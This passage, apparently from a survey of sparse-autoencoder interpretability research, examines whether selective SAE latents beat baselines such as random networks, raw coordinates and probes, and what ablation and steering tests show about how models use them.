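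Trained and random networks do differ in some settings. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained one, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that rare words in language often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare or easy to identify from the input.

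The most informative difference between trained and random models was in how many different tokens a latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens in its strongest examples. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where most latents responded to one token or a few. A high spread isn't enough to identify an abstract latent, because the meaningless latents in the noise control also had a consistently high spread.

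### True labels that nobody had to learn

One reply to these results is that the SAEs were right about the random networks. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Suppose an input x is a sparse combination of underlying features z, so that x = Dz. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random linear layer keeps the same sparse features but moves them to new directions, where an SAE can look for them. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in toy experiments the structure also survived nonlinear layers, and random layers sometimes made the data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers. Their noise control still supports the general idea, because label scores were good for random weights with real text but not for trained weights with noise.

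A random network can reach 0.78, as in the opening example, if one of its latents detects a single word. Suppose 60% of medical passages and 4% of other passages contain the word "patient". A latent that fires only on that word will have an AUROC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.04)/2 = 0.78, whether or not the network was trained. The correct label for this latent is "the word 'patient'" rather than "medical text", in a trained network as well as a random one.

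If a latent fails to beat random networks, its score is not evidence that training created the selectivity. Its label may still be correct, and an engineer who only wants a detector may not care where the selectivity came from. The trained network may also use the feature, since a network can use information already present in its input. A latent that does beat random networks may still have the wrong label, because training can also produce detectors for writing style or document format.

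Another way to separate trained from random networks is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed and check whether the same latents reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs on a random GPT-2 also got high detection scores, but that their latents didn't reappear. The paper proposes reproducibility as an additional check. Failing it is weak evidence against a label, because many latents fail to reappear even in trained models.

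### Raw coordinates against a trained dictionary

Xiao and Wilson tested whether SAE latents are better detectors than the network's raw coordinates. They used three small language models and three datasets (emotions, news topics and film reviews), and trained SAEs with either 8 or 32 active latents per input, giving 18 settings. In each setting, they chose one latent per class on 600 texts and scored it on 1,200 others, then did the same with raw coordinates.

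The raw coordinates had a higher AUROC than the SAE latents in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838. Xiao and Wilson caution that these are not 18 independent replications, since they compared each of nine raw scores with two SAE settings. The candidate pools also differed, because the SAEs had 1,024 latents while the raw search covered the dimensions of the model's final hidden state, rotated to match its output layer. The SAEs were small and each was trained on only 2,400 texts, so the result may not hold for large public SAEs.

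AUROC also favours raw coordinates over sparse latents, because a raw coordinate has a different value for nearly every text, while a latent that is usually zero produces ties. Suppose 10% of passages are medical, and a latent fires on a third of those and on nothing else. Its AUROC is 0.67. A raw coordinate whose average is one standard deviation higher on medical text, with a bell curve in each group, scores 0.76. But if the researcher flags the same number of passages with each, all of the latent's flagged passages are medical, compared with about 45% of the coordinate's. Losing to a raw coordinate on AUROC therefore shows that the SAE didn't produce a better ranking of the whole test set, but not that the latent's label is wrong or that the coordinate deserves the same label.

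The best raw coordinate is also selected by a search, so its chance AUROC is above 0.5. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for concepts in single dimensions of four language models, using only each dimension's sign. Their score for a dimension equals the AUROC of its sign, regardless of which sign marks the concept. For 175 concepts such as animals and professions, the best dimension averaged 0.85 to 0.88. For random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile was 0.63 to 0.65. So raw dimensions can be strong detectors, at least for isolated words.

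Later results from *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) favour SAEs. The researchers trained one on a model of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In the last layer, the best latent averaged an AUROC of 0.88 for 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.78 for the best raw dimension. For abnormal waveform shapes, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.83.

The study searched 8,192 SAE latents but only 768 model dimensions, and it chose the best of each on the same test recordings it used to report their scores. Chance alone can't explain a gap of 0.10, because for a diagnosis with 150 positive cases among 15,000 recordings, the larger search would raise the best chance score by only about 0.015. A more serious possibility is that any 8,192 varied directions would include some good ones. Comparing the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size would test this.

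Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with baselines on trained language models. For the baselines, they froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. In the headline results, the baselines scored close to the full SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated label scores, 0.69 versus 0.72 on classification with one latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts.

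The baseline with the closest results was only partly random. Training could move each latent's direction as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to the start. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, classification accuracy still matched the full SAE at one sparsity setting (0.70 for both), but the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. The classification result matters most for selectivity, because it suggests that among tens of thousands of latents, some will separate a broad category such as profession or language even if nobody trained their directions.

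*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect how fine-tuning changes a model, then repeated its own analysis with random directions as a control. The change was real, but the random directions detected it too, so the paper doesn't present the result as evidence about SAE features.

SAEs do better in comparisons of interpretability than in comparisons of detection. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents in Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, and found that the latents' activations were significantly easier to predict from a written explanation. Even the neuron that best matched a latent had almost nothing in common with it. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that principal component analysis recovered a similar pattern of brightness and signal quality, but combined clean and noisy activity in one direction.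 The SAE gave them separate latents, which are easier to name.

Some latents, however, nearly duplicate a neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined SAEs with 262,144 latents on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. By the paper's fairly loose standard, about 4% of the latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a single neuron's output. These accounted for 19% of the activity and 76% of the latents that reappeared in an SAE trained from another seed. A reproducible latent may therefore be one that the researcher could have found without an SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends comparing every new dictionary method with neurons.

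### What a probe can find that a latent can't

A supervised probe uses the domain labels to combine all the activations, so it gives a rough idea of how much information about the domain they contain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the 113-task comparison mentioned earlier. They took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the latents whose means differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 latents. The other methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

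The team tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding SAE probes to their options. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. When SAE probes were included, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help on average with few examples or unbalanced classes either. When the training data contained wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in direct comparisons. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, they often did worse.

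The choice of baseline can make SAE probes appear to win. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the team took each latent's maximum over the whole text but kept the baselines on the last token. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that learned which tokens to attend to. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that studies with better results for SAEs used different pooling, classifiers and baselines, so they don't necessarily contradict this one. In the electrocardiogram study, a probe on the latents scored 0.946 for diagnoses and one on the raw activations scored 0.929, but the latents were max-pooled and the raw activations averaged, which might account for the difference.

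Probes still outperform SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known, so faulty labels can't explain the gap. *SynthSAEBench* reports an average F1 of 0.974 for probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE.

A single latent normally loses to a probe. A latent that covers only cardiology will lose to a probe for medicine, yet "cardiology" may be the right label for it. The loss rules out the claim that the latent holds everything the network represents about medicine, and it is a reason not to use the latent as the only detector. If a latent matches the probe, that is stronger evidence that it covers the domain, but only for the kind of text the researcher tested. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

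A probe and a latent can also rely on the same spurious cue. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic regression on the raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation. If the researcher had only compared the two scores, the probe would have seemed to confirm that the latent detected AI writing. Comparing texts that end in the same character would have revealed the problem.

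## Does a selective latent show what the model uses?

A latent can beat every baseline and still have no effect on the output the researcher cares about. In the neutrino model, latent 640 separated bright, clean events from the rest, but removing it hardly changed the predicted direction. Researchers disagree about what this means for the label.

Some researchers treat a label as a description of what the network represents. In their view, the events that activate latent 640 justify the name "bright-clean", and how the rest of the network uses the latent is a separate question. Others think that a name suggests a role in the computation, and that researchers should demonstrate this role by intervening on the latent before naming it. Leavitt and Morcos, for instance, want researchers to verify that the properties they study matter to how a network functions.

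Research on probes gives some support to the demand for interventions. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

### What observed activations leave open

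Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason why no selectivity score can show whether a model uses a latent. Suppose latents A and B always have the same value on natural text, and the outputs of three networks depend on them differently.

| Output of the network | Output when A = B = 4 | Output after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| 2B − A | 4 | 8 |

All three networks give the same output on every natural text. A researcher who only records activations and outputs will therefore get the same correlation, rank test and probe coefficient for latent A in each network. But removing A has no effect in one network, lowers the output in another, and raises it in the third. Collecting more natural text won't distinguish the networks as long as A and B stay equal.

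The general argument works the same way. Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of its activations x, and let x₁ be one of the observed activation vectors. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so F and F_ζ fit the observations equally well. If an intervention changes the activations by ū on average, its average effect under F_ζ differs from its average effect under F by ū·ζ. When ū points even partly in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, ζ can be chosen to give the intervention any average effect. No statistic computed from the observations can rule these alternatives out. An AUROC for a domain label contains even less information about the effect, because it doesn't involve the model's output.

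In the data Guo and colleagues used, the condition nearly always held. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. However, they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. This left at most eleven prompts per group, and eleven points can vary in at most ten directions. Activations from a large and varied collection of text would vary in many more directions, which would weaken this argument.

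The result also applies only to someone who has nothing but the observations. A researcher who has the model can calculate the gradient ∇F, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. The predicted effect of an intervention is then

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where H is the activations on a prompt, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and the average is over prompts. In the example, the gradient with respect to A is 0, 1 and −1 in the three networks, which distinguishes them immediately. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradients for every latent at once.

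Guo and colleagues also prove that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and α has exactly three parts. The first arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that a slope fitted across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. The second comes from anything that varies with the latent but isn't part of the edit, like latent B in the example. The third arises when the size of the edit is correlated with the model's sensitivity across prompts, which can happen when a researcher removes a latent but not when they add a fixed amount to it.

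### Predicting what an edit will do

The team tested these predictions on four models with one SAE each: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks included completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", adding numbers and finding antonyms. The output was the log-probability of the right answer. For each latent, the team compared predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe, which estimates across prompts how the output changes with the latent's reading at the last token. They then made the edits and measured their effects.

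| Test | When they planned it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer slightly, for 380 pairs of latent and task | In advance | Gradient closer than the probe to the real effect in all 380 |
| Set one latent to zero | In advance | Gradient got the sign right in 91–97% of cases, the probe in 17–35% |
| Steer by a latent's maximum activation | Afterwards | Gradient still closer than the probe in about 98% of cases or more |
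| Choose up to ten latents and set them to zero on new prompts | Afterwards | Choosing by gradient had larger effects than choosing by correlation, rank test or probe in all 28 comparisons |

The small steering steps are the weakest of these tests. They typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and the gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change, so it was almost certain to predict their effect. Setting a latent to zero is a better test because it removes everything the latent contributes.

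The probe's 17–35% looks worse than guessing mostly because the probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the team counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In a later analysis, probes that averaged over all positions seldom predicted zero, but the effects they implied were still roughly 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's. The gradient predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 or more in GPT-2 and Llama, but at only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

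The comparison with rank tests is the most relevant to AUROC. The team used the Mann-Whitney test to find latents whose activity was higher or lower when the model gave the right answer a high probability. Removing these latents had less effect than removing the ones with large gradients. The study's design partly explains this, since the gradient method was designed to find latents with a large effect on the same output that the team measured. The gradient method also had no clear advantage over FDFI, a more elaborate observational method that allows for dependence between latents. It did better in 23 of 28 comparisons, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

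A latent's rank can be a poor guide to its effect. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first changed this to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403. The team chose this example afterwards, using a rule that allowed only tasks on which the gradient method had done better. They had also predicted in advance that interactions between latents would explain most of the gradient's error when they removed a whole set, but this was true in only one of the four models.

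### Enriched latents under ablation

A latent's activations can be good evidence about its effects without determining them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses ablation tests to measure how good this evidence is for latents labelled by their most enriched next token. The latents came from two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and the researchers accepted a label if its enrichment was above 4.

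They first checked whether this rule would accept meaningless latents. For each of four SAEs, they tried a random direction, one scrambled and one noisy copy of the most enriched latent's direction, and a latent that almost never fires. The rule rejected all 16. But none of the 16 had an enrichment above 1.2, while the original latents used for the copies had at least 137, so the researchers acknowledge that this was a weak test.

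They then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations on new text. If the latent helps the model predict its labelled token C, the model's loss (its prediction error) should rise more where C comes next than elsewhere. The test statistic is

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{other}}{SE}$$

where ΔL_C is the average rise in loss where C comes next, ΔL_other is the average rise at all other positions, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A label passes if S is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. Suppose removing a latent raises the loss by 0.30 before C and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. S is then 2.5, and the label passes. A latent whose removal raises the loss by 0.30 everywhere has an S of 0 and fails, although it clearly matters to the model.

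The researchers excluded latents whose token was too rare and a few that had no suitable control, which left 405. The pass rates given earlier, 45% for the enriched latents and 0.5% for the matched controls, come from these 405.

Enriched latents were about 90 times as likely as controls to pass, but most still failed, so each side of the dispute can cite these rates.

The test misses some real effects. To measure how many, the researchers used gradients to construct directions that should affect each token, then removed them. On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the enriched latents passed, so low sensitivity probably doesn't explain most of the failures. But on one layer of Pythia-410M, removing the constructed direction hurt predictions of the token less than other predictions 93% of the time, so failing the test there is only weak evidence against a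 latent. The constructed directions may also have stronger effects than typical latents, in which case 90% overstates the test's sensitivity.

The choice of intervention also matters. When the researchers switched latents on where they are normally inactive, 65% of the labels passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. They ran no matched controls for this second intervention, so it is unknown how many unrelated latents would have passed it.

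The researchers fixed the main comparison on September 1, 2026, before their first run with matched controls, but revised the procedure after seeing its result. After the revisions, the pass rate fell from 46% to 45% for enriched latents and from 7% to 0.5% for controls. One revision was to label latents by the next token instead of the token on which they fired. A label for the next token is already close to a claim about the model's output, so a label such as "medical text" might do worse.

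### Steering one latent and measuring several concepts

A latent can pass the ablation test for one concept and still affect others, because the test averages over everything else. Mueller and colleagues measure these side effects with steering-based selectivity, which is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the other concepts. They computed it for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on sentences generated from a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of a concept, such as "science" for subject area, they chose the latent whose activation correlated most with that value.

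The latents looked well separated when judged by their activations. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten latents. The team therefore expected steering to be selective. They set each chosen latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the concepts changed.

The intended concept increased, but many others changed too. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the training data. For a science latent, the other concepts have seven possible values in total (three for sentiment and two each for voice and tense), so a score of 0.29 would mean that each value moved about half as much as "science" did. The highest score for any single latent was 1.29.

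Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between latents don't explain the side effects. Two latents can act independently while each changes several concepts, so showing that they don't interact isn't enough to call either one selective.

The study covers only four concepts and uses artificial sentences. Probe readings at the last layer are also not the same as changes in what the model writes. Steering at five times the maximum may cause side effects that would not occur at normal strengths.

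### Latents that detect and latents that control

The side effects may also have occurred because Mueller and colleagues mainly steered the latents that best detected each concept, which may not be the ones that control it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores, one for each role. Both scores start from the 20 output tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, according to the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores.

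- The input score takes the tokens that activate the latent most strongly and measures what share of them are among those 20.
- The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce one of those 20 tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience," when the researcher raises the latent.

The team scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while latents in the last third showed the reverse. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Raising its activation moderately had no clear effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81,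 and raising its activation made the model write about hair.

The input score counts only tokens that a latent both fires on and promotes. A latent that fires on drug names and promotes units of dosage would score zero, however selective it was for medicine, so a low score doesn't mean that a latent detects nothing. The study therefore shows that latents often respond to one thing and promote another, which is a weaker result than showing that selective latents have no effect.

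Filtering latents by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on AxBench, where SAEs had done poorly, but that gain is relative to AxBench's published scores. In their own runs, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. Feature splitting may therefore spread control of a behaviour across latents that are not all among the most strongly associated with it.

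Some latents both detect a property of text and control whether the model's output has that property. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team that develops the Qwen language models, describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on that answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English. This is a single chosen case, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

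### When an intervention misleads

Removing a latent and finding no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, because other latents may have the same effect. Suppose five latents are each active on medical text, and the model adopts a clinical style if any of them is active. The model would then keep its clinical style on medical text until all five were removed.

Leavitt and Morcos think this kind of redundancy could explain why earlier studies of class-selective units reached conflicting conclusions. In one of those studies, selectivity seemed unimportant when units were removed one at a time but beneficial when many were removed cumulatively. In another, removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class it was selective for. Gains on other classes could hide the loss.

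To avoid the problem, Leavitt and Morcos intervened during training. They added the class selectivity index to the training objective, which let them make all the units in an image classifier more or less selective. In one network, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. So a network can be accurate without class-selective units if it is trained without them, but an ordinarily trained network may still use the ones it has.

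An intervention's effect can also be a poor guide to how the model normally uses a latent, because a large edit may create activations that no real text would produce. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for 65–74% of the latents that FDFI had selected. Even setting a latent to zero can be abnormal if the latent is nearly always active. Researchers can reduce this risk by making smaller edits or by substituting the latent's value from another real input.

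The outcome also depends on which output the researcher measures, as it did for latent 640. Guo and colleagues measured only the probability of the right answer, so a latent that changed the style of an answer could have seemed to have no effect.

### Which claims need an intervention

Guo and colleagues accept that activation statistics are useful for finding candidate latents. They ask for interventions only to support claims about what an intervention will do. The evidence needed for the "medical text" latent therefore depends on the claim.

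| Claim about latent 4,211 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It responds to medical text and not to other text | Activations on labelled, held-out text |
| It is a good detector of medical text | Precision and sensitivity at a stated threshold, on realistic text |
| Raising it makes the model write about medicine | Steering at the intended strength, with a check that the text stays coherent |
| The model uses it to answer medical questions | Removal or replacement within the normal range, measured on those answers and compared with matched control latents |
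| It controls medicine and little else | Steering, with several other concepts measured |
| The model does not use it | Removal alone and together with similar latents, on several outputs, with a positive control |

Only the first two claims need no intervention. For these, it is reasonable to treat the label as a description, so latent 640 can keep the name "bright-clean" whether or not it affects the predicted direction. The label "medical reasoning" goes further, because readers will assume that the model reasons with the latent.

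An intervention can't replace the selectivity test. Latent 973 in the neutrino model had a large effect on the predicted direction but failed the selectivity test, so a researcher who relied on the intervention alone might have mislabelled it.
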